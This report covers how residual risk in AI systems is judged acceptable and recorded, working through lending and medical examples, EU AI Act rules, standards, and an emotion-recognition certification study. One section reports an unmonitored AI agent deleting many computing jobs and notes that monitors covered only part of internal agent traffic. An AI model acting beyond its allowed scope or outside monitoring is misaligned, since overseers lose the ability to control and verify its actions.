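The conflict between fairness and accuracy is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the automated lender, and 700 of the men and 600 of the women would repay. Suppose the bank has chosen to compare overall approval rates instead of rates within income bands. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 70% of the men and 60% of the women. To narrow the gap without changing the number of loans, the bank has to reject some men who would repay and approve the same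 number of women who wouldn't.

| Gap in approval rates | Men approved | Women approved | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 700 | 600 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 points | 680 | 620 | 40 | 98% |
| 3 points | 665 | 635 | 70 | 96.5% |
| 0 points | 650 | 650 | 100 | 95% |

Each point by which the bank narrows the gap adds ten wrong decisions. If its targets are a gap of at most three points and an accuracy of at least 98%, it can't meet both.

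The bank has to choose which target to miss and justify the choice. Comparing the protection requirements, as the catalog suggests, doesn't settle it, because the lender's ratings for fairness and reliability are both high. The bank might prefer the six-point gap, arguing that a loan a woman can't repay harms her as well as the bank. Women's groups might argue for the three-point gap because unfair wages explain why fewer women could repay. An assessor could reasonably accept either argument.

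The trade-off in this example is unavoidable because it follows from the repayment rates. But real models also make mistakes that those rates don't cause. If the lender rejects many women because it treats part-time work as a sign that a borrower will default, better income data could reduce both the gap and the number of wrong decisions. A developer who calls a trade-off unavoidable should therefore show which other models and data it tried.

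Poretschkin and colleagues add that someone with authority in the organisation must confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks. In the lender's case, that person works for the bank.

### Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to answer the same question. Under Article 9, they must manage the risks that remain even if they meet the Act's other requirements. According to paragraph 5, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, their measures must be such that the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the system's "overall residual risk" are "judged to be acceptable". A provider therefore fails this test if it neglects even one hazard, or if the risks are each tolerable but too high in total.

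The paragraph also sets an order for the measures. The provider first has to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, so a warning in the manual can't replace a feasible design change. For risks it can't eliminate, the provider has to add mitigations and controls where appropriate. It also has to give the organisations that use the system the required information and, where appropriate, training.

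Article 9(5) doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management process. The paragraph sets no acceptable level of risk and gives no method for combining hazards into an overall risk. It also doesn't specify whether a system's benefits can offset its risks, or whether cost matters. The phrase "technically feasible" suggests that cost doesn't justify a poor design, but paragraph 4, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures.

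Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Taken literally, this would exempt a severe risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, even though such a risk might be a reason to keep a system off the market. Counting it in the system's overall residual risk would be more sensible.

These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment that postponed the duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would otherwise have applied.

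### A standard without acceptable levels

A European standard is supposed to fill in the details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

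The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, took public comments on a German and English version from 11 September to 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It makes the provider's management responsible for the policy behind those criteria. Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and an annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The draft defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm.

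If the EU adopts the standard in this form, a bank could set its own limit on unfair rejections, show that it stays within that limit, and be presumed to comply with Article 9. An authority could still challenge the limit as badly justified, but would have no official figure to compare it with.

### Four tests applied to one system

Other fields have had to decide what is acceptable for much longer, and their tests can give very different answers for the same system. Suppose a health service plans to use software that looks at photos of moles and either refers the patient to a dermatologist or sends them home. Each year 100,000 patients use it, of whom 100 have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Family doctors do this job now and miss ten of the 100. Suppose that a quarter of the patients with a missed melanoma die because of the delay. The invented figures for each arrangement are:

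| Arrangement | Melanomas missed | Deaths from delay per million patients |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctors, as now | 10 | 25 |
| Software alone | 8 | 20 |
| Software, with a nurse checking borderline photos | 5 | 12.5 |
| Software, with a dermatologist checking every photo | 1 | 2.5 |

British safety law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, employers have had to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the nurse costs €200,000 a year and finds three more melanomas, which prevents 0.75 deaths on average. If the health service values preventing a death at €2 million, her work is worth €1.5 million, so the service has to hire her. Having a dermatologist check every photo costs €10 million and prevents one further death. That cost is about five times the benefit,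 so the service could argue that it is grossly disproportionate, although British law sets no fixed ratio.

*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act's "acceptable residual risk" using ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) and the principles of precaution and proportionality. This would give providers a usable method. But the Act requires design measures as far as technically feasible, without mentioning cost, so a court might expect more than ALARP does.

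French railway engineers have long used a simpler test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable system it replaces. The mole software passes this test without the nurse, because it misses eight melanomas and the doctors miss ten. To apply the test, the health service would need reliable figures on how often doctors miss melanomas, and for many human decisions nobody has collected such figures. Software can also pass the test while making some patients worse off. Suppose ten of the 100 melanomas are in people under 40, and the doctors miss one of those while the software misses four. The software still passes because it misses fewer melanomas overall. The test also lets the health service leave out the nurse, even though she would save lives at little cost.

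Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk and tries to reduce each risk enough to meet them. If that isn't practicable, the manufacturer can accept the risk only if evidence shows that the benefits of using the device outweigh it. The manufacturer then weighs the overall remaining risk against the benefits. For the mole software, the main benefit might be that patients get an answer in a day instead of six weeks. The manufacturer would need clinical evidence that faster answers help more patients than missed melanomas harm.

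ISO 14971 also lets the manufacturer set the acceptable levels of risk, and the draft AI standard follows it closely. But this is easier to defend in medicine, where the person who takes the risk usually hopes to gain from the treatment. In automated lending, the bank and its successful applicants get most of the benefit, while the people it wrongly rejects suffer most of the harm.

A regulator can also set fixed numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested two for industrial hazards in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is normally intolerable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. ALARP applies between these limits, and all four arrangements for checking moles fall in that range.

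Using either limit alone would be a mistake here. A limit of one in a million would forbid every arrangement in the table, including the family doctors, while one in 10,000 would allow software that missed 39 of the 100 melanomas. Still, fixed limits chosen for the specific use are the easiest for an outsider to check and the hardest for a developer to manipulate. For the mole software, a good rule would combine a maximum share of missed melanomas, an ALARP test for further precautions, and a check that no group of patients does worse than before.

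### Risk tiers for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can't easily weigh benefit against risk for each use, because customers use the same model for thousands of things. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, instead asks them to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

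For each of these risks, the developer defines tiers based on what the model can do, and can also use other measures, such as the model's tendency to behave in a certain way or an estimate of the risk. The tiers have to be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

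For cyberattacks, a developer might define one tier as helping a skilled attacker work faster, and the next as breaking into a typical company network without human help. It could test for the second tier on simulated networks and set the threshold at breaking into half of them.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin because, according to the Code, the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out its full abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. In the example, the developer might treat the model as having reached the higher tier once it breaks into 35% of the networks instead of 50%. If the risk with safeguards is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer has to act before proceeding, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

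The Code is stricter than Article 9(5) in one way, because the developer must commit to measurable thresholds before it knows which tier its next model will reach. But the developer still chooses the thresholds, the size of the margin and the safeguards that make a higher tier acceptable, so two companies could follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

The Code requires some separation of roles inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Ideally, the manager who wants to release a model should not be the one who tells the board that the release is safe. But the people who hold these responsibilities can all be employees of the same company, and all of them may gain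 from the release.

A developer that follows the Code gets less legal protection than one that follows a harmonised standard. European Parliament Research explains that the Code creates no presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### Combining many risks into one verdict

Both the AI Act and the Code require a judgement on the overall risk, but neither gives a formula. Researchers, including some who had worked on the Fraunhofer catalog, looked for a formula in twelve frameworks for assessing AI risk. They started with an OECD database, selected countries with at least five laws or policies on new technologies, and added frameworks from EU institutions and earlier reviews. They left out company frameworks, purely academic proposals, and questionnaires with no way of evaluating the answers.

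The researchers compared how each framework defines risk, how far it quantifies risks, how much guidance it gives on combining them, and whether it combines them differently depending on the system's use. They then studied five in depth, including the catalog and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST.

Some of the frameworks reviewed take the highest rating in any dimension as the overall risk, one averages the scores, and Canada's questionnaire adds up points and deducts some for mitigations. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Suppose a system scores 4 out of 4 for fairness risk and 1 for each of the other five dimensions. Taking the highest rating gives 4, which makes the system look dangerous, while averaging gives 1.5, which makes it look nearly harmless.

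None of these rules changes with the system's use. The frameworks that do consider its use give only general advice, such as to weigh the risks against each other. The frameworks also differ on how much risk to tolerate. About as many recommend minimising risk as recommend accepting some in return for benefits, and only NIST's includes benefits in its definition of risk. Half of the frameworks help assessors quantify risks, but mostly by assigning points to verbal ratings such as "moderate", so the points are no more objective than the ratings.

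The sample is small and leaves out the frameworks of companies like OpenAI, but these findings come directly from the frameworks' texts, so they depend little on the researchers' judgement.

The researchers recommend having experts from law, ethics and the relevant field decide how much weight each dimension should get for a particular use, such as lending. This would make audits of competing products easier to compare and keep developers from choosing the priorities that suit them. But weights let a good score make up for a bad one. If fairness counts for half and the other five dimensions for a tenth each, the system in the example scores 2.5, around the middle of the scale. Its excellent data protection doesn't help a woman whom the bank rejects because of her origin. The catalog's rule that one unacceptable dimension makes the whole application unacceptable is better for such cases, and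 experts could keep it while using weights for the smaller gaps.

### Who should judge?

Letting the provider judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable has practical advantages. The provider knows the system best, can change the design while that is still easy, and can be liable if something goes wrong. A regulator would have to learn about thousands of products before it could set sensible limits for all of them. But the provider has the same incentive to be lenient in this judgment as when it rates its system's inherent risk.

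*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) criticises the Act for treating "trustworthy" as if it meant "having acceptable risks". The paper reviews research on trust in public-sector AI and concludes that this is too simple and that the Act may not win citizens' trust. People might distrust a system that deserves trust, or rely on one that doesn't. This is a good reason not to present a provider's judgement that a risk is acceptable as proof that the public accepts it. The judgement may still be correct, since a system can be safe even if people dislike it.

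Fraser and Bello y Villarino focus more on how to make the judgement. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) argued that the Commission's original demand to reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable, because a provider can almost always do a little more. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which allowed reasonable judgements about costs and benefits. Since such judgements involve values as well as facts, they wanted regulators to give detailed guidance or take part, and affected people to have a real say. The final Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but doesn't require them to consult anyone outside the company about what is acceptable.

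Asking the people exposed is difficult because they disagree with one another. In the lending example, narrowing the gap from six points to three means rejecting 15 more men who would repay and approving 15 more women who wouldn't. These men and women don't know in advance that they will be in those groups, and the women might welcome the loans at first and regret them later. The bank could consult a consumer organisation, an equality body and a debt advice charity, but it would still have to decide what to do if they disagreed.

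The bank is in the best position to measure how many wrong decisions each setting causes, and an auditor can check its figures. But whether three points of fairness are worth 30 extra mistakes is a value judgment, and the bank's knowledge of its model gives it no special authority to make it. A public body could set an outer limit for lending after hearing from borrowers, and leave the bank to justify its choice within that limit. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, national authorities can already order a provider to act if a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. By the time they step in, however, the bank may have been rejecting people for years.

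The standard could have set such limits in advance, but its drafters left them to providers. Outsiders can also find it hard to learn how the standards bodies make such decisions. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

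## How is the remaining risk recorded and kept up to date?

Whoever accepts a remaining risk should write down what it is and why it is acceptable. Otherwise, their successor may know that a bank's lending system passed its audit, but not that it still disadvantaged women in one income band or that the bank had already rejected two ways of fixing this.

### A sample entry for the credit lender

A usable record has a separate entry for each remaining risk. It covers the risk, the measures against it, any criterion that the system still misses, the reasons for accepting the gap, and the options that the organisation rejected. It also needs a signature and an expiry date. With invented figures, an entry for the automated lender might look like this:

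| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Women in the lowest income band get fewer loans than men in the same financial position. Of the 6,000 women in this band who apply each year, about 240 miss out on a loan. |
| Applies to | Model version 3.2, online applications for consumer loans |
| Measures | Reweighed training data; monthly calculation of the approval gap; staff review when an applicant complains |
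| Unmet criterion | Target: a gap of at most 3 points in every band. Measured in this band: 4 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2). |
| Verdict and reason | Non-negligible but acceptable. Accuracy is 98%, which just meets the reliability target. Narrowing the gap to 3 points would lower it to 97.5%. |
| Options rejected | Separate cut-offs for men and women: unlawful, according to the legal department. Analysing applicants' bank statements: would narrow the gap without losing accuracy, but conflicts with the data protection objective. |
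| Signed by | Head of consumer lending, 1 February 2027 |
| Expires | 31 January 2028, or earlier if the bank changes the model or the loan terms, or if the gap over the past six months exceeds 6 points |

The entry leaves out the cost of closing the gap because, under the Fraunhofer catalog, only a conflict with another dimension can justify leaving the gap open. The rejected options matter for the same reason. If the bank later finds a way to analyse statements without storing them, the conflict disappears and the gap is no longer justified.

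The last row uses a six-month period because monthly figures would vary too much by chance. If 500 women and 500 men in the band apply each month, chance can move the measured gap by 5.6 points in either direction. Over six months, that margin shrinks to about 2.3 points. A limit of 6 points then gives a false alarm about 4% of the time if the true gap is still 4 points, and detects a gap that has doubled to 8 points about 95% of the time.

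*Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026), a Fraunhofer white paper, includes "decision records" in its method for AI projects and describes how the German company BITMARCK uses them. Software engineers have kept similar records for years. When they change a decision, they usually keep the old record, mark it as superseded and write a new one. The bank should do this too, because someone investigating a complaint about a loan refused in March needs to know what the bank knew in March.

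### What the catalog, NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

In the Fraunhofer catalog, the chapter on each dimension ends with a summary in which the assessor brings together the remaining risks from all of the dimension's risk areas and gives one of the three verdicts. The summary helps a reader notice when several small gaps affect the same people. It is less useful for tracking deadlines, since the gaps may need review at different times. The bank could keep one entry per gap and compile the summary from those entries.

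In Manage 1.4 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to document the residual risks to "downstream acquirers" of an AI system and to its end users. The accompanying playbook suggests noting which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred to someone else or barely mitigated.

Manage 1.4 has two weaknesses in a case like the lender's. First, it defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this leaves out the four-point gap, because the bank has partly mitigated it. The framework's introduction uses a better definition from ISO, the risk that remains after treatment. Second, the item mentions only buyers and users. The lender's users are bank staff, but the people its system may harm are applicants. The introduction does mention affected individuals and communities, so an organisation that follows the spirit of the framework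 would include applicants too.

The EU AI Act divides the information about a high-risk system between two documents with different readers. The provider has to write the technical documentation before it puts the system on the market, keep it up to date, and hold it for the authorities for ten years. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include:

- a description of the risk management system,
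- the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for,
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination,
- test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign,
- changes that the provider makes during the system's lifetime.

The reasons for accepting a risk belong in the first of these, but the annex doesn't require a separate entry for each remaining risk. Whoever signs a test report confirms a measurement, which is a smaller responsibility than accepting the remaining risk.

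The instructions for use go to the organisation that runs the system. They must cover the system's accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs. The European Commission's 2021 proposal also required providers to tell users about the residual risks they had judged acceptable, but the final Article 9(5) omits this requirement. A bank that buys a lending system should therefore learn when the system tends to go wrong, but may not learn why the vendor considered this acceptable or what else the vendor could have done. The bank would have to ask for that information in the contract.

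### When the customer inherits the risk

A record can also pass responsibility for a risk to someone else. The *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), does this openly. Its criteria are voluntary and apply to cloud services that use machine learning. Customers usually can't inspect such a service, so an auditor examines the provider's processes and safeguards and writes a report. On robustness, for example, the report should explain what kind the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and what its limits are.

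The customer then has to decide whether this is good enough for its purpose. BSI assigns any other residual risks to the customer, "who will be responsible for them should they occur". This is partly reasonable, because a cloud provider may not know whether a customer is sorting holiday photos or deciding on loans. But a customer can only take responsibility for a risk it understands. BSI does not choose the auditors or read their reports, and it tells customers to analyse the reports themselves, first when they choose a service and then regularly, for example once a year.

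A bank that skipped this analysis could easily think the report covered more than it does. AIC4 covers bias only where it affects information security, and an AIC4 audit doesn't establish whether the provider handles personal data lawfully. The bank would therefore learn almost nothing from a good report about whether women get fewer loans. The bank should copy each limitation in the report into its own record and make an employee responsible for it. Rejected applicants have no contract with the cloud provider and probably never see the report.

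The criteria are also becoming outdated. BSI wrote them mainly for techniques such as random forests and deep neural networks. They don't explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, which now plays a large part in training language models. BSI has decided not to update the current version while international work on testing continues.

### Why a verdict goes out of date

Even an accurate entry describes a system at one time, with one set of users. The most common change is **data drift**, in which the inputs gradually become different from those in the tests. Suppose the lender wrongly rejects 1% of creditworthy employees and 5% of creditworthy self-employed people. If the self-employed make up 10% of creditworthy applicants, the overall error rate is 1.4%. If the lender then advertises to self-employed people and their share rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 2.6%, although the model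 hasn't changed.

The meaning of the inputs can change as well. After a sharp rise in rents, an income that used to be enough to repay a loan may be too low. This is harder to detect than a change in who applies, because it shows only once borrowers default.

**Model updates** can invalidate a test result. Retraining a lending model to recognise fraud better might change its decisions about people with unusual jobs. A bank that rents its model should also find out whether the vendor can replace the model without changing its name, because the version number in the record would then not reliably identify the model in use.

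**New uses** of a system fall outside the existing evidence about its risks. If a bank starts using loan-approval scores to set interest rates, tests of who gets a loan don't show which borrowers are charged too much. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which can include a change of purpose.

**New attacks** can increase the risk even if the system and its honest users stay the same. For example, applicants might discover that a certain job description nearly always leads to approval and share it online.

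The catalog by Poretschkin and colleagues covers such changes under its "control of dynamics" risk areas. For reliability, a criterion might require the bank to repeat its tests whenever the share of self-employed applicants has moved by five percentage points. For transparency, it might require the bank to check after every update that the explanations it gives applicants still match how the model reaches its decisions.

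Autonomy and control is the only dimension without such an area. That seems a mistake, because people's reliance on a system also changes over time. A loan officer who questions one recommendation in ten during the first month may question hardly any after a year of mostly good ones. The chapter does include measures for operation, and a careful assessor can add a check for changes in reliance there.

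An audit before launch can judge only the plan for monitoring, so an entry that depends on monitoring should expire early, perhaps three months after launch. To renew the entry, the bank would have to produce the first monitoring results and show that somebody had read them.

### Eleven months without a safeguard

An entry can also be wrong from the day someone signs it, if one of its measures isn't working everywhere. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons, classifiers that check conversations with a model and block dangerous ones. In August 2026, the company's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the biological classifiers had failed to cover part of its traffic for eleven months.

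The affected traffic came from platforms where people hired through outside vendors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this safeguard, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

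Anthropic later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in everything these people had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review is fairly good evidence for this, although staff would have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

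Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms in that report, and has now corrected the rating to low. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) summarises the August assessment of biological risk as low but not negligible. The rating for misaligned models also rose from very low to low, but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. None of the August report's four ratings is above low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

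Anthropic made a correction of one step, which may look small for a gap of this size, because it thinks the gap probably did little harm itself but suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers a different part of the report, so it doesn't test this reasoning.

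The case shows why an entry should state where each measure operates, and why someone has to test the measure in each of those places. Reviewers received no warnings from the feedback platforms, but they would also have received none if the classifier had been working and found nothing. Staff could check that it was working by regularly sending a harmless test message through every route to the model and confirming that the classifier blocked it as intended.

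The record also needs to state how much each measure covers. ai.rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of another category of internal traffic, which included the cybersecurity incidents. An entry that listed only "monitoring of internal use" would not show this difference. In another incident, an AI agent that the monitoring did not cover deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

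Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and issues separate reports on model behaviour in between. The classifier gap ended in April, but the corrected rating appeared only in August. Regular reports are useful to outsiders, but the company should update its internal record without waiting for the next one. If each entry in that record lists the safeguards it depends on, staff who discover a failed safeguard can look up every affected entry and suspend acceptance of the remaining risk that day.

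## What happened when researchers put a real system through the procedure?

Three researchers in Graz, Austria, have published one of the few detailed accounts of an assessment with the Fraunhofer catalog. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald applied the catalog to an art installation that reads viewers' faces, and the system failed. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), they rebuilt and improved the software, then passed it. Both times they mainly wanted to learn about the procedure.

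The installation, RIOT, is a film by the artist Karen Palmer about a dangerous riot. The viewer stands in front of a screen while a webcam photographs their face at intervals. EmoPy, a free software package, classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the plot continues.

The researchers assessed only the part of the system that receives a centred picture of a face and returns an emotion. Nobody had disclosed the trained model or the list of emotions that the installation used, so the researchers assumed that this part was EmoPy's standard network, unchanged. Their findings may therefore not hold for the installation that visitors saw in New York in 2018.

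### Four medium ratings and two low ones

| Dimension | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Medium | The system processes pictures of faces and links its output to a person's behaviour, but hardly affects anyone's rights. |
| Autonomy and control | Medium | It influences what viewers perceive, but only during the film. |
| Transparency | Low | A lack of explanations makes the system no less safe and hardly less useful. |
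| Reliability | Medium | A wrong emotion spoils the experience but does no major harm. |
| Safety and security | Low | A malfunction can't injure anyone or cause significant financial damage. |
| Data protection | Medium | Live pictures of faces are personal data, though not especially sensitive or secret. |

The four medium ratings call for examining 12 risk areas. The researchers covered seven because they examined only two dimensions, fairness and reliability. In the first study, they said that two dimensions were enough to understand the procedure, and in the second, that they had no time for the others.

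That is a sensible way to limit a research project, but the catalog permits skipping a dimension only after a low rating. Readers can challenge such a rating because it is a judgement about possible damage, and a lack of time is not evidence about that damage. Nobody checked what happens to the webcam pictures, or whether viewers know that software is interpreting their faces. The studies also can't support a verdict on the whole application, because two dimensions rated medium were not examined.

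No dimension got a high rating, yet the EU AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. Open Universiteit's *Emotion Recognition Systems under the AI Act* explains that the Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education and treats them as high-risk elsewhere. The legal category covers the technology in almost any setting, including a police interview, while the catalog's ratings apply only to this film, where a mistake only changes the plot. Autischer and colleagues note that open-source software is generally exempt, but not if a company brings it to market as a high-risk system. That company would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, whatever the catalog's ratings.

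### The first attempt: documents but no developers

The team behind EmoPy had stopped working on it years before. Autischer and colleagues used the published code, several articles, a TED talk and a promotional video as the system's documentation. The lead developer answered questions, but some details were hard to recover after so long. The researchers filled the remaining gaps with assumptions.

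EmoPy failed on both reliability and fairness. The researchers judged that it worked well enough for its purpose, but its documentation was incomplete and nobody had tested its robustness properly. They thought it could pass on reliability once someone fixed these problems. It was further from passing on fairness, because its developers had not defined which groups it might disadvantage or chosen a fairness metric.

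The researchers had no information about the gender, race or age of the people in the pictures, so they couldn't tell whether the system treated anyone unfairly. It failed because the catalog requires the developer to show that the system is fair, and a system without that evidence fails even if it treats everyone equally.

In an ordinary assessment, the assessor reports a gap, the developers close it, and the assessor checks again. With no developers to close gaps, the researchers could only declare the system certifiable or not certifiable as it stood. A company that wants to use abandoned open-source software has the same problem. It can reject the software or take over development, but nobody is there to answer the assessor's questions.

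Missing records were the main obstacle. The catalog's questions about auditability cover record-keeping, but the low risk rating for transparency had let the researchers skip them. That rating was reasonable, since viewers of a film don't need to know why the plot changed. Auditability would be better as a compulsory part of every assessment.

### The second attempt: a rebuilt model

The researchers rebuilt EmoPy's network with current software to get a system they could change, and named the result EmoTorch. This baseline version chose the right emotion for 53.88% of the pictures in its validation set. Random guessing among four emotions would be right 25% of the time.

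The researchers then looked at the probabilities behind the choices. For each picture, the model divides 100% among the four emotions, and its confidence is the share that the top emotion gets. The average was only about 27%, when the lowest possible value is 25%. They also calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

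Entropy ranges from zero, when one emotion gets 100%, to 1.386 (ln 4), when each of the four gets 25%. The baseline's entropy was 1.38, so its probabilities were almost those of a pure guess.

Still, it was right about twice as often as random guessing would be. The training method may explain the mismatch. It used a loss function called cosine proximity, which rewards a model for getting the proportions between its four output numbers right, whatever their overall size, so the training did not push the numbers towards realistic probabilities.

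The low confidence still matters. An installation might sensibly continue with a default plot whenever the software's confidence in its estimate of the viewer's emotion is below 50%, and with this model nearly every viewer would get that plot.

The researchers replaced the loss function, enlarged the network and added a third collection of photos, which brought the total to 23,630 photos. They made ten altered copies of each photo, for example with dim lighting, blur, or bars across the forehead to imitate headbands. They also labelled every face by gender, race and age group so they could measure fairness for the first time.

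| | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy gap by gender | not measured | 3.56 points |
| Largest accuracy gap by race | not measured | 7.85 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | not measured | 45.61% |

The improved model did slightly better on women (69.78%) than on men (66.22%). It was right for nearly 70% of the faces labelled Caucasian, 67% of those labelled Asian and 62% of those labelled African-American. The researchers went through the catalog's questions again and concluded that the system now met the requirements for both dimensions.

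### What an outsider would challenge

The same researchers built the system, chose the targets and judged the result. They acknowledge that an independent assessment would have provided additional validation. An outsider could accept all of the study's numbers and still disagree with its conclusion.

The improved model passed for reliability partly because its accuracy exceeded a minimum of 60%. Autischer and colleagues give no reason for this figure and first mention it together with the result, although the catalog requires a justification for every target. Fromberg, Nielsen and colleagues report in *Beyond Accuracy* that benchmark accuracies often exceed 90% in controlled settings. A minimum of 90% may be too high for an exhibition, which is harder to control than a laboratory, but the choice of 60% still needs to be justified.

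One could derive an accuracy threshold from the film. Suppose the plot branches three times and the mistakes are independent. With an accuracy of 68.19%, about 32% of viewers would get the right branch every time (0.6819³). At the 60% minimum, only about 22% would. The artist could decide what share of viewers must get the right branch every time for the work to make sense, and calculate the required accuracy from that.

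The researchers tested the baseline and the improved model on different pictures. The improved model's data included the new collection and only half of the original "calm" pictures. The baseline scored 51.29% on one collection and 60.80% on another, so some of the 14-point improvement may come from easier pictures. It is also unclear how well the baseline represents the original system, which had 15,640 parameters, about nine times as many as the baseline.

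Autischer and colleagues count the rise in the model's average confidence from 27% to 78.7% as an improvement in reliability. Under the catalog, however, uncertainty estimates should be realistic, so predictions made with 79% confidence should be right about 79% of the time. The baseline's confidence was far below its accuracy, while the improved model's is about ten points above. The gap is much smaller, but overconfidence is more dangerous because users are more likely to trust a mistake made with high confidence. An outsider would want to see the accuracy at each level of confidence, not just averages.

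Accuracy on blurred pictures was 54.89%, below the threshold. The researchers accept this because whoever sets up the installation can keep the camera in focus. That is reasonable if the operating instructions require a focused camera and someone checks for it, because the reliability verdict depends on it.

For people aged 70 or over, the model was wrong more often than right, and its accuracy was at least 22 points lower than for any other age group. Autischer and colleagues did not fix this gap because they found no more training pictures and because older people are not the installation's main audience. They say it would need fixing before anyone certified the system for other uses. Yet in their final assessment, they describe the demographic gaps as acceptable across all the categories they tested.

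Under the catalog, the only valid excuse for a non-negligible gap is a conflict with another dimension, and neither reason is such a conflict. The intended audience is also a weak excuse because a public exhibition can expect visitors over 70. The researchers could have made a better case by arguing that the gap is negligible, since a visitor whom the system misreads only sees a different film. That argument depends on the harm being small, so it would not apply to a system that affects someone's job or freedom.

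An outsider would also ask how many pictures of older people were in the test. A score of 45.61% requires at least 57 pictures, with 26 correct answers. If there were 57, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 58%, and even the upper end would be below the threshold.

The study calls a racial gap of 7.85 points acceptable without stating a limit. That gap means the model misread African-American faces about a quarter more often than Caucasian ones.

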